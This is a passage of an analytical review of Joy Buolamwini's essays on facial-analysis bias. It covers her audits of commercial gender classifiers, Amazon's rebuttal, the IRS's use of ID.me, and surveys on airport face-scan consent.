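# Joy Buolamwini's op-eds and essays on AI bias, 2018 to the present

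## The research and the organization behind the essays

Joy Buolamwini is a computer scientist, artist and campaigner who studies how software handles people's faces. She earned her first degree at the Georgia Institute of Technology, studied at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar, and then earned a master's degree (2017) and a doctorate (2022) at the MIT Media Lab. In 2016 she founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a US group that campaigns against harmful and biased AI. In her master's thesis, *Gender Shades* (2017), Buolamwini gave the League three jobs: raising public awareness through films, talks and exhibitions, finding bias through research and by building tools that others can use, and reducing bias by supplying better test data and working practices. The League's research has since widened from faces to auditing in general. For example, the League lists a report on paying outsiders who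 find harms in algorithms, as software firms pay people who find security holes.

From 2018 Buolamwini also made the case in opinion pieces for the national press. The main ones are:

- June 2018: *The New York Times*
- February 2019: *TIME*
- January 2022: *The Atlantic*
- November 2023: *TIME*
- January 2024: *The New York Times*, with the law professor Barry Friedman

Buolamwini's essays from 2018 and 2019 draw on her technical research, mainly two audits of commercial software. Neither audit tested what most people mean by "facial recognition", so the terms need defining first.

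### Four tasks that often share one name

Face-processing software does at least four different jobs, and both the essays and their critics often run them together.

Face detection determines whether a picture contains a face and where it is. A phone camera does this when it draws a box around each person's face. The other three tasks need this step first, and Buolamwini warned in the thesis that a detector working badly for some groups can be a hidden source of bias in the later tasks.

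Facial analysis, in the narrow sense, estimates an attribute of a face, such as gender or age, without identifying the person. Some digital cameras use a version of it to take the picture when the subject smiles.

One-to-one verification checks a face against a single claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. It can fail by rejecting the owner or by accepting a stranger.

One-to-many identification searches for a face in a database of many people. Police do this when they compare a still from a shop's camera with a collection of mug shots. The larger the database, the more false matches a search is likely to produce. If a program wrongly matched two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, that would be a rare nuisance on a phone, but a search through a million mug shots would turn up about ten wrong people.

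In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Buolamwini (2019) used "facial analysis" as the general term for a family of tasks that includes recognition. She did so because a law that covered only recognition would leave police free to search video by skin tone, which can assist racial profiling without identifying anyone.

The incidents that prompted the research involved the first two tasks, detection and facial analysis. As a graduate student, Buolamwini built Upbeat Walls, an art installation in which people steered colored patterns by moving their heads. According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, the commercial face-tracking software was so unreliable on darker skin that the team needed a lighter-skinned member to demonstrate the piece in public. Buolamwini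 then submitted photographs of herself to several commercial programs. Some detected no face, and others detected her face but got her gender wrong, a failure of facial analysis. In the story Buolamwini tells most often, software could not detect her face until she put on a white mask. She dates this to 2015 in her 2019 *TIME* essay, *Artificial intelligence has a problem with gender and racial bias*.

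Applying these findings on gender classification to police searches requires an inference. Buolamwini told MIT News that the same data-driven techniques are used to guess a person's gender, unlock a phone and look for a suspect. That is a good reason for suspicion, since a program trained on few dark-skinned faces may do badly at any of these tasks, but it does not show how large the error will be in each. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) left open whether the gaps they had measured would persist in other tasks and called for further work. Federal tests of verification and identification have since examined that question.

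### The coded gaze

Buolamwini attributes such failures to the "coded gaze", the way the priorities and prejudices of those who build AI end up in the systems. According to Buolamwini's master's thesis, the term first appeared in a Medium article in May 2016. The article called for an "Inclusive Code" movement, which became the League. That November, the Museum of Fine Arts in Boston showed *The Coded Gaze*, a short film that includes the line "Machines view the world through a coded gaze" (quoted in Emory University, 2019).

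Buolamwini's definition of the coded gaze has changed slightly over the years. In the thesis and the *TIME* essay, it is a bias in AI that can lead to exclusion or discrimination. In *If you have a face, you have a place in the conversation*, an interview with the journalist Tonya Mosley, she emphasized the people building the technology more. She called the phrase a cousin of the "male gaze" and the "white gaze" and said it concerns who has the power to shape technology and whose preferences go into it. *Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits*, her doctoral thesis (Buolamwini, 2022), extended the definition to the ways discrimination "and other harms" become embedded in algorithmic systems.

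An outsider can test a product on pictures and count the mistakes to show that it works worse for one group. Showing that the builders' priorities caused the gap requires knowing what data they used and what they chose to check, and none of the companies that Buolamwini audited had documented its training data.

### Gender Shades

Buolamwini did the counting with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who was then a graduate student at Stanford and later joined Microsoft Research. They began with the photo collections researchers used to test face software. In one of these, a US government set called IJB-A, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women, so a program could misjudge every darker-skinned woman in it and still score above 95%. In another, Adience, 86.2% had lighter skin.

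Buolamwini and Gebru made their own dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with a high share of women in parliament, some with mostly darker-skinned populations and others with mostly lighter-skinned ones.

"Gender Shades" labeled faces by skin type instead of race, because skin color varies widely within a race and racial categories differ between countries. Three annotators, including the paper's two authors, rated each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale that dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk. A surgical dermatologist then supplied the definitive label. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. These broad groups allowed for labels that might be one type off because they were based only on photographs.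 The scale itself is skewed toward lighter skin, since three of its six types can apply to people perceived as White. The annotators labeled gender based on names, titles and appearance, using two categories because the tested products did.

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through the gender classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. The table gives the share of each group that the software assigned to the wrong gender.

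| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, and none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. (Buolamwini's testimony to Congress misprints that figure as .08%.) For women with the darkest skin, type VI, MIT News reports error rates of 46.5% and 46.8% for two of the products, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

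Unlike the other classifiers, Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so darker skin alone cannot account for its errors. Nor can being a woman, since it misclassified only 6.0% of lighter-skinned women. Its errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women. For this reason, "Gender Shades" argues for intersectional testing, which reports results for combinations of traits.

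Microsoft's results show how a good overall score can hide a gap of this kind. Take 1,000 faces in the same proportions as the benchmark:

- 213 are darker-skinned women, and at 20.8% the software gets about 44 wrong.
- 250 are darker-skinned men, and at 6.0% it gets 15 wrong.
- 233 are lighter-skinned women, and at 1.7% it gets about 4 wrong.
- 303 are lighter-skinned men, and it gets none wrong.

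That makes 63 mistakes in 1,000, or 93.7% accuracy, a figure a company could put in a brochure. Yet 44 of the 63 mistakes, about 70%, fall on a group that makes up 21% of the faces. Now keep the four error rates and change only the mix of people, to that of the government's IJB-A set. The expected mistakes drop to about 22 in 1,000 and accuracy rises to 97.8%, although the software is no better for anyone. (This is arithmetic, not a test result; the photographs in IJB-A are less uniform than official portraits, and the real error rates on them would differ.)

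Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether photo quality could explain the errors on darker-skinned women. Nearly all the darker-skinned women in the benchmark sat in African parliaments, and Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. They therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members ranged widely in skin type. The pattern held there, with error rates for darker-skinned women of 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. All of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women. This is decent evidence against the photography explanation, though the South African portraits included only about 27 lighter-skinned women for comparison.

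Gender Shades is less informative about the cause of the gap. It suggested that skin color might not be fully responsible, since skin color might go together with facial shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that the training pictures underrepresented. The paper established that three products on sale in 2017 had a large gap on easy pictures, in which people faced the camera in fairly even light. It predicted more errors on harder pictures.

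### The follow-up audit

Deborah Raji, an engineering student at the University of Toronto, audited the commercial services again while interning at the Media Lab in the summer of 2018 (Do, 2019). Raji and Buolamwini (2019) published the results the following January in *Actionable Auditing*. To find out whether publicly naming companies had made any difference, they put the same portraits through new versions of the three original products in August 2018. They also added two companies that the first study had not named: Amazon, whose software police were using, and Kairos, a small face-recognition firm whose chief executive had responded publicly to Gender Shades.

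All three original companies released new, more accurate versions within seven months of the first audit's publication. Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and error for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, but only from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate at all three companies.

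Amazon's and Kairos's classifiers performed much like those of the first three companies had a year earlier. Amazon's was wrong on 8.66% of faces overall and on 31.37% of darker-skinned women. Kairos's error rates were 6.60% and 22.50%. Neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. Amazon attacked the audit, in part by insisting on the distinction between facial analysis and facial recognition. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) describes how a group of researchers defended the audit.

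The timing suggests that public naming contributed to the improvement, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. But there was no earlier measurement of Amazon or Kairos, so nobody can say how fast the unnamed companies were improving. IBM also appears to have started work on its new model months before Buolamwini sent the companies her findings in December 2017. When the first study came out, Ruchir Puri of IBM told MIT News that the company had been working on the model for eight or nine months, which would put the start in mid-2017. He said the model was not specifically a response to the paper, although IBM had taken up the questions Buolamwini raised.

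The score also depends on how answers are counted. On its own replica of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, whereas Raji and Buolamwini accepted whichever gender the software rated as more likely. The companies may also have tuned their products to this kind of portrait without improving them as much on other pictures. They did not have the benchmark itself, but the first paper explained how to rebuild it.

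Both audits are now out of date, since they tested software from May 2017 and August 2018, and IBM left the facial recognition market in June 2020. The second audit excluded any portrait in which the software found no face, so its error rates do not include the kind of failure that had led Buolamwini to look for a white mask.

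## The first two essays: The New York Times in 2018 and TIME in 2019

*The New York Times* published an opinion piece by Buolamwini online on June 21, 2018, four months after Gender Shades came out and on the same subject. It ran in print the next day as "The Hidden Dangers of Facial Analysis", the title Buolamwini (2019) gave for it in written testimony to the House science committee.

### "When the Robot Doesn't See Dark Skin"

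*When the Robot Doesn't See Dark Skin* begins with two failures of face-detection software. In college, Buolamwini programmed a robot that could not detect her face, so she used her white roommate's face to finish the assignment. Later, at the MIT Media Lab, she resorted to wearing a white mask to be detected. The two projects were separate and some years apart, which makes it harder to blame one faulty program. But both failures were in detecting a face, which neither of her audits measured.

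Buolamwini then turns from faces to AI in general. She introduces the coded gaze and adds that the priorities and prejudices behind it may be "conscious and unconscious", so the harm need not be intended. She also cites research that found bias against Black people in the results of tools that inform sentencing decisions, and research that found that systems for choosing who sees an online advertisement can discriminate by race and gender. Because neither kind of system needs a photograph, these examples make the problem look as if it extends well beyond cameras. They are weaker support for the coded gaze, however, because a sentencing tool can pick up bias from police and court records whoever designs it.

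According to the Algorithmic Justice League, the piece also uses HireVue's hiring software as an example. The Salt Lake City company sold a tool that scored job applicants partly on their facial expressions in video interviews. HireVue (2018) responded on July 9 that it had always been committed to testing for bias and preventing it. The company dropped the facial scoring in March 2020. It said, in SHRM's *HireVue discontinues facial analysis screening*, that its analysis of applicants' words had improved so much that the images no longer added much. HireVue did not credit the essay in that explanation, and nothing else links the decision to it.

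Buolamwini looked abroad for a remedy. In the passages that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *When the robot doesn't see dark skin* reproduces, she writes that Canadian law requires companies such as Facebook and Amazon to get informed consent before they collect a person's unique face information. She adds that Article 9 of the European Union's data protection regulation requires express consent for biometrics. The second claim is a little too strong, because explicit consent is only one of several grounds on which Article 9 allows the use of such data. Consent rules also don't address the complaint that opens the essay, because they let people refuse to have their face data collected but don't make the software work on their faces. Job applicants who need the job may also not feel free to refuse.

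Buolamwini closes the essay by asking "everyday people" to support lawmakers, activists and public-interest technologists who demand transparency, equity and accountability in AI. Her next essay is more specific about what to demand.

### The *TIME* essay and its figures

*TIME* ran that essay in February 2019, in an issue on optimism that the film director Ava DuVernay guest-edited. Buolamwini again starts from the white mask and draws a second concept from it, the "exclusion overhead", which is the burden on people when a system does not allow for human diversity. She frames it as a question of how much a person must change to use the technology.

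An error rate does not capture this overhead. Once Buolamwini had put on the mask, the software found a face, so a log of the session would have recorded a success. The same is true of when she used her roommate's face to finish the assignment. She does not propose a way to measure the overhead, which would be hard because many of the people who bear it do not appear in test results.

Buolamwini names IBM, Microsoft and Amazon and writes that the companies she evaluated had error rates of no more than 1% for lighter-skinned men, while for darker-skinned women errors "soared to 35%". The first figure is right. The second is IBM's result from the first audit, the highest error rate among the three companies tested. Microsoft's was much lower, and Amazon was not in that audit.

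Raji and Buolamwini had published the follow-up on January 24, about two weeks before the essay. The essay leaves out the improvements they found at IBM and Microsoft, so it gave readers an outdated picture of both companies. The omission is odd, because the newer results suited her argument. Amazon's 31% error rate was nearly as high as the old maximum of 34.7%, and Amazon sold face software to police. The improvements at IBM and Microsoft suggested that public testing worked. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025), a paper on automatic gender recognition, still gives the 34.7% figure in the present tense.

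Buolamwini adds that leading companies' systems had failed to classify the faces of Oprah Winfrey, Michelle Obama and Serena Williams correctly. Three chosen cases do not show how often such errors happen, but they fit the essay's closing argument that art and storytelling can explore the emotional and historical side of algorithmic bias in ways that statistics cannot. Buolamwini had already made a spoken-word piece, "AI, Ain't I A Woman?", about software misgendering famous Black women. Readers may well forget the percentages and remember that software classified Michelle Obama as a man, and the risk is that they will judge the error rate by that one case.

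### Who builds the systems, and what causes the errors

Buolamwini blames the errors on underrepresentation in both the technology workforce and the data. She writes that fewer than 2% of technical employees at Facebook and Google were Black, and that women made up about a fifth of the technical staff at each of eight large companies that Bloomberg had evaluated. These figures cannot show that a different team would have caught the problem, but her own history is some evidence for it. She writes that being a Black woman and an outsider in AI let her spot issues that many of her peers overlooked.

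As an example of skewed data, Buolamwini cites a government collection of faces that was 80% lighter-skinned and less than 5% women of color. This description fits IJB-A, except that she and Gebru had counted darker-skinned women, a category that leaves out the many women of color with lighter skin. IJB-A was also a collection for testing, so its imbalance would not cause errors the way lopsided training data would.

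Two months before the essay, a team mostly from IBM had published a test of whether skin tone caused the errors. For *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the parliamentary benchmark with 1,204 portraits and ran IBM's August 2018 classifier on them. It correctly classified the gender of 82.5% of darker-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group. The team then digitally lightened the skin and left the rest of each face unchanged. If skin tone were causing the errors, this should have corrected most of them. The classifier went from wrong to right on 5 of the 212 darker-skinned women with one lightening method, and on 9 with a second, more realistic method.

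Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type was not the cause of the errors. That is a fair conclusion for the average portrait, since most scores barely changed. But the classifier had initially misclassified only about 35 of these women, so nine corrections is roughly a quarter of its errors, and skin tone may have made the difference in some close cases.

The gap remained when the team cropped the hair out of the pictures and used other classifiers. Hair had at first seemed a more likely cause, because the original classifier was right about 92% of darker-skinned women with long hair and only 75% of those with short hair. The team found signs that classifiers relied on the shape of lips, eyes and cheeks, and treated makeup as a strong indicator of a woman.

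This means that "doesn't see dark skin" is a poor explanation of the gender errors, though it may explain the incidents with the robot and the mask. Buolamwini's call for more varied data could still be right, because faces and makeup habits also differ between groups, and a classifier has to learn those differences from examples.

### The moratorium and the Safe Face Pledge

Buolamwini's main demand in the *TIME* essay was a moratorium on police use of facial analysis and recognition, including on drones or body cameras "for lethal operations". She cited the racial bias that researchers, the League and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had found, and the history of racist police brutality. She did not say how long the moratorium should last or what would end it.

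She also promoted the Safe Face Pledge, a set of public promises for companies that sell face software. The League had written it with the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, and Conn (2018), in *FLI Signs Safe Face Pledge*, announced the support of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. Under the Algorithmic Justice League's *Safe Face Pledge*, a company agreed:

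- not to supply software for finding or identifying targets where someone may use lethal force
- not to knowingly sell governments products that escape public scrutiny
- not to sell to police for criminal enforcement unless a legislature had publicly considered the harms and authorized the use
- to test for bias, submit its models to outside benchmarks and publish the results
- to write these limits into its contracts and report on its compliance within six months

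The pledge was milder than the moratorium because of its condition on police sales, which a city council could have met by holding a hearing and voting yes.

Three companies had agreed to sign the pledge when the essay appeared. Biometric Update's *Algorithmic Justice League calls on facial recognition companies to pledge ethics* names them as Simprints, which makes biometric tools for development work in Africa and South Asia; Yoti, a British identity company; and Robbie.AI, which analyzes faces in real time. Neither of Buolamwini's audits had covered any of the three. The League had also urged IBM, Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Amazon to sign, but none of them was among the launch signatories.

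The two organizations ended the pledge in February 2021. The Algorithmic Justice League notes this on the pledge's website but gives no reason. The short list of signatories suggests that the pledge ended because a voluntary promise does little when the largest sellers stay out. By then, IBM had left the market and Amazon had paused sales to police on its own terms.

### The dispute with Amazon and ITIF

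When the *TIME* essay appeared, Buolamwini was already in a public dispute with Amazon. Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud division, had attacked the follow-up audit the day after it received press coverage. He wrote in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that facial analysis and facial recognition are separate features of Rekognition, Amazon's face software, and that facial analysis is mostly meant to help people sort photographs. He said the two use completely different technology and training data, so a test of facial analysis cannot measure facial recognition.

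Wood also objected that the audit had tested a version that Amazon replaced in November 2018, and that it had not applied the 99% confidence threshold that Amazon recommended for police work. He reported two tests by Amazon. In the first, the new version classified gender in more than 12,000 pictures of people from six ethnic groups, with no significant difference in accuracy among the groups. In the second, Amazon compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces and found no false matches at 99% confidence.

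The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, sided with Amazon. ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019) conceded that some facial analysis systems had done worse on darker and female faces. It mainly criticized journalists for reporting a test of gender classification as a finding about police searches. ITIF called the two technologies "as different as apple trees and apple sauce" and said police do not use software to determine the gender of people they meet. To show how much the threshold matters, it cited the much lower error rate that IBM had reported for its own classifier, but it wrongly attributed the follow-up study's IBM figure to the initial study.

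Buolamwini answered on Medium in late January. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* summarizes her argument that recognition and analysis both depend on detection. She also said gender classification can help police narrow a search. She asked how many customers had moved to the new version, and noted that Amazon had not given enough detail about the people in its test pictures for anyone to assess the result. On confidence scores, she replied that software can assign a high score to a wrong answer.

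Evidence from IBM's classifier partly supports that last reply. Muthukumar and colleagues found that the classifier gave almost every darker-skinned woman a very high score for one gender or the other, including women it misclassified. Still, IBM's own test at 99% confidence suggests that a strict threshold removes many mistakes. But the classifier then gives no answer for scores below the threshold, and if most of those scores belong to one group, that group still gets worse service.

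The threshold also protects no one if customers ignore it. The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, one of Rekognition's few publicly known police customers, told Gizmodo that it neither set nor used one. Its analyst Chris Adzima told O'Brien (2019), in *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*, that people made the decisions. He said the software only proposed likely matches from about 350,000 mug shots, so its bias did not carry over into any action. This argument assumes that the software's suggestions don't influence how an officer judges the proposed faces.

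A group of AI researchers disputed that assumption in an open letter that reached the press in early April. VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis* quotes their warning about "automation bias", the tendency to judge a computer's answer to be more correct than it is. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a recent winner of the Turing Award, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon. Gebru also signed, so the group was not wholly independent of the research it defended. The letter had about 45 signatories by the time Computerworld published *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition*.

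The letter rejected Wood's claim that facial analysis and facial recognition are completely different. It said that many researchers see them as closely related and that developers can use recognition datasets to train analysis models. Bias in one was therefore "cause for concern in the other", especially in police work. The letter asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police while no law governed its use.

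Wood and ITIF were right that the audit had not measured false matches. The 31% was not the chance that a police search would pick the wrong Black woman, though some coverage could have led readers to think so. The researchers were also right that this did not rule out problems in the police product. "Cause for concern" is a modest claim, and the shared methods justify it. A public test of Rekognition's searches, with results for each group, would have settled the matter. Wood's test of a million faces came closest, but he published no breakdown by skin type or gender, and he used a threshold that a real customer did not use.

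Some evidence concerned recognition directly. In 2018 the ACLU had used Rekognition to compare members of Congress with mug shots, and the software falsely matched people of color at twice the rate of their white colleagues. The *TIME* essay alludes to these findings, so its case for a moratorium did not rest on gender classification alone. Later in 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests face recognition, reported on many vendors' software. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the rates of false matches differed between demographic groups by orders of magnitude. This supports the letter's inference about the field as a whole but gives no figure for Amazon.

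### The objection to inclusion

Amazon and ITIF objected that Buolamwini had overstated the errors. The software developer and organizer Nabil Hassein had argued from the left that correcting them might make things worse. Hassein's *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017) appeared before either essay and addressed the League by name. Hassein supported the League's goals in the abstract but asked who would gain from machines that reliably identify Black people.

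In response, Hassein pointed to the police, whose face databases Georgetown researchers had found to include half of American adults. Baltimore police had used the technology to identify people who took part in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death. Hassein argued that Black people have no reason to want the software to read their faces as long as such institutions control it, and that "by refusing to don white masks" they might gain some temporary cover. The essay proposed banning police from using the technology and developing ways to fool it. Hassein also rejected more diverse hiring as a remedy, arguing that Black police officers had proved as likely as white ones to commit racist brutality.

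Collecting better data can do harm even before anyone uses it. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, describes how Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta had their faces scanned in return for $5 Starbucks gift cards. It links this to "predatory inclusion", the scholar Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's term for programs that include marginalized people in ways that do them more harm than good.

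One weakness in Hassein's argument is that software can fail on a face in two ways. It can miss the face, as it missed Buolamwini's, which gives the person some cover, or it can match the face to a stranger's, which makes the person a suspect. The gaps that NIST found were in false matches, so for many people bad software raises the risk of wrongful suspicion.

In the *TIME* essay, Buolamwini calls for both inclusion and a moratorium, which in principle answers much of Hassein's case. If police may not use the software, making it more accurate does not help them. Her "full spectrum inclusion" also goes beyond adding faces to datasets to include marginalized communities in developing and governing AI. A community with a real say in governance could reject a system altogether.

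The *TIME* essay never explains why police should stay away from software that works equally well for everyone, though Buolamwini did argue this elsewhere. When the pledge launched, she said that the technology "regardless of accuracy is not immune to abuse", and she made the same point about mass surveillance in *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing* (Buolamwini, 2019). The *TIME* essay bases its call for a moratorium on "what we know now" about bias and on the record of police brutality. A company that fixed its error rates could claim to have dealt with the bias, and the essay gives police brutality only half a sentence.

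Companies also responded very differently to the two demands. They have a commercial reason to make their products work on more customers, and IBM's chief scientist told O'Brien that the exchange with Buolamwini had informed a new database of a million faces. They had no similar incentive to stop selling to police. For more than a year after the *TIME* essay, Amazon kept selling its software to police while the software was getting better at reading darker faces. Amazon announced a one-year pause in June 2020 and extended it the following May. ACLU staff credited years of pressure from civil rights groups, but Amazon gave no reason for the extension, according to Common Dreams (2021).

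## Essays against government face scans and police AI, 2022 to the present

Buolamwini's next three major essays are about public agencies that use face software, while the earlier two were mostly about the companies that sell it. Her focus also shifts from how often the software is wrong to whether people can refuse it.

### The *Atlantic* essay and the tax agency's face scans

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, had hired ID.me, a private company, to check the identity of people using its website. New users photographed an identity document and took a selfie, and software compared the two faces. POGO, a government watchdog group, warned that from the summer of 2022 taxpayers would need a face scan to get a tax transcript or confirm a payment.

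In *The IRS Should Stop Using Facial Recognition* (January 2022), Buolamwini first objected to how ID.me defined "facial recognition." In its white paper, the company acknowledged both one-to-one verification and one-to-many identification but used the term only for identification. This excluded its selfie check from a category that the public associated with false arrests. She argued that this wording should make people doubt the company's trustworthiness.

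On January 24, ID.me said that it did not use one-to-many matching. Two days later, the day before the essay appeared, its chief executive, Blake Hall, acknowledged that the company did use it on some selfies to catch prolific identity thieves. In *Three Key Problems with the Government's Use of a Flawed Facial Recognition*, the ACLU asked what the company was comparing those selfies with. It argued that searching millions of stored photos would produce many more errors, and that using a private list of suspected wrongdoers would raise questions of due process.

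The essay's conclusion extends well beyond ID.me. In a passage that MIT News quotes, Buolamwini writes that government should adopt no biometric technology "to police access to services or benefits", and "certainly not without" weighing the dangers, testing by outsiders and the consent of those exposed. Readers could take this as a ban or as a set of conditions for adoption. The Markup, which interviewed her that week, took it as a ban.

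A ban would not depend on the software being biased, and ID.me was also failing people for more ordinary reasons. The Markup describes how the security writer Brian Krebs failed the automated sign-up and was told he would wait three hours and 27 minutes for a video call. The Algorithmic Justice League also objected that anyone who used ID.me gave up the right to join a class action against it.

On February 7, eleven days after the essay appeared, Ron Wyden announced that the IRS would "transition away" from face verification (Common Dreams, 2022). Wyden, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, had asked the agency to drop it earlier that day. Republican senators had written to the IRS a few days before, worried about a private company holding taxpayers' face data.

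The IRS retreated only partly. According to The Hustle's *The IRS and facial recognition, explained*, on February 21 the IRS announced live video chat with an agent as a new option but kept the face scan. The IRS also kept using ID.me, and in 2025 taxpayers could still verify their identity through the company by either method.

The essay was at most partly responsible for the outcome. POGO and the ACLU were making the same case, senators of both parties had objected, and ID.me had damaged its own credibility. Activists were also gathering signatures through a campaign called Dump ID.me, which later targeted the company's contracts with other agencies and some 30 state unemployment offices. In his announcement, Wyden mentioned only his own request.

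### The case for face verification

ITIF, the think tank that had sided with Amazon in 2019, argued in *IRS Was Wrong to Give In to Hysteria* (2022) that the IRS had given up a useful defense against fraud. Criminals try to steal billions of dollars in tax refunds and other payments each year. ITIF said a face does not need to be secret, because it is hard to impersonate. A "liveness check" tests whether a selfie shows a person in front of the camera or a photo taken from the internet.

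This relies heavily on the liveness check. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), the scientist who presents NIST's face tests, rates faces as much easier to steal than fingerprints or irises because social media is full of them. ITIF's argument also offers little to an honest taxpayer whom the system rejects. The video call helps that person more, provided the wait is short.

In *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition*, former Homeland Security official Stewart Baker (2022) attributed the gaps between groups largely to "a couple of technical issues" that recent software had reduced. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* supports him on failures to match two photos of the same person, which often result from poor photography, such as too little light on dark skin. But false matches between different people vary by group even when the photos are excellent. NIST says this can happen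 when a group is underrepresented in the training data, as Buolamwini had been saying since 2018.

### Consent at the airport gate

In TIME's *The Face Is the Final Frontier of Privacy* (2023), Buolamwini describes boarding a delayed international flight on the way to an awards ceremony in Venice, when a gate agent told her to step up to a camera. She knew that US citizens could refuse, and she had campaigned against this use of the technology, but she hesitated because people were queuing behind her, she had paid for the trip, and she feared that the agent would see her as a troublemaker. The only sign she could find was partly hidden behind the gate agents and used the term "biometric identity" instead of "facial recognition".

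She asked aloud to opt out. The agent glanced at her passport without answering, let her board, and kept directing other passengers to the camera.

Buolamwini argues that consent given under these conditions is coerced, and that airlines and the government then cite the number of scanned faces as proof that the public accepts the scans. Delta had said that only 2% of passengers opted out of its trial. Buolamwini compares this with a survey of 191 travelers that the League ran that summer. In the survey, 89% reported seeing no sign about facial recognition, and only three people (1.6%) said anyone had told them they could opt out.

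"Coerced" is a strong word for what happened to her, since nobody threatened her and refusing had almost no consequences for her. Her point about opt-out rates is stronger. A passenger who doesn't know she can refuse hasn't agreed to anything by walking past a camera, so a low opt-out rate is weak evidence of what the public wants.

In the essay, Buolamwini calls for gate agents to tell every passenger about the right to refuse, for penalties when companies or agencies coerce people, and for a right to have airlines delete face data. She cites Facebook's deletion of a billion faceprints as proof that deletion is possible. She wants the coercion to stop "regardless of accuracy", whereas in her 2019 *TIME* essay she argued for a police moratorium mainly because of bias.

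### The airport survey, 2023 to 2025

The League kept collecting responses about the checkpoints of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), where a camera compares each traveler with the photo on their identity document. In *Comply to Fly?*, Buolamwini, Raman and Dean (2025) report on 864 responses received up to June 2025. Their main results use 420 of these, which cover 91 airports from March 2024 onward, when the TSA considered the program fully operational. They left out responses about border officers and boarding gates.

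About 99% of the 420 said no officer had told them they could opt out, and 55.5% had seen no sign saying so. Among those who asked to opt out, 195 of 237 succeeded. Another 174 had not asked, and they gave these reasons:

- 83 did not know they could.
- 48 said the camera scanned them before they had the chance.
- 35 felt uncomfortable asking or feared the consequences.
- 8 simply answered that they had not asked.

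Some accounts come closer to coercion than Buolamwini's own. Officers gave 23 respondents false information, such as that the scan was mandatory, that refusing would put them on a list, or that the police would be called. Of the 192 who described how officers treated them, 130 reported bad treatment.

These percentages do not describe travelers in general, because the League circulated the survey on its website, on social media and in newsletters, as part of a campaign that told people about their right to refuse. About 58% of the respondents who answered the question had asked to opt out, compared with the 2% that Delta reported. The share reporting bad treatment is probably too high, since travelers whom an officer had insulted had more reason to fill in the form. More than half of respondents saw no sign, and the share among ordinary passengers may well be higher, because people who had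 heard from the League were more likely than most to look for one.

Survey respondents from the operational period were more likely to have seen a sign than the 310 from the trial period, but officers were no more likely to mention the right to refuse.

Buolamwini and colleagues quote the TSA's stated policy that travelers may decline the photo, that declining "will not take longer" and that nobody loses their place in line. In a 2020 privacy assessment, the agency identified the risk that passengers would not know a camera was photographing them, and it relied on signs and other public information to address it. The survey is decent evidence that the signs were not enough, because that conclusion requires only that a good number of people missed them.

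The League now wants the TSA to halt the program until the public has debated it and Congress has approved it, and says any later version should scan only people who opt in. This goes much further than the spoken notice Buolamwini asked for in 2023. In May 2025, staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, recommended keeping the program voluntary and setting up a complaints procedure.

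The program grew from 16 airports in early 2023 to more than 250 by May 2025, with over 430 planned. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that non-citizens entering the country must take part and that the government keeps their photos for 75 years.

### Waivers for police AI

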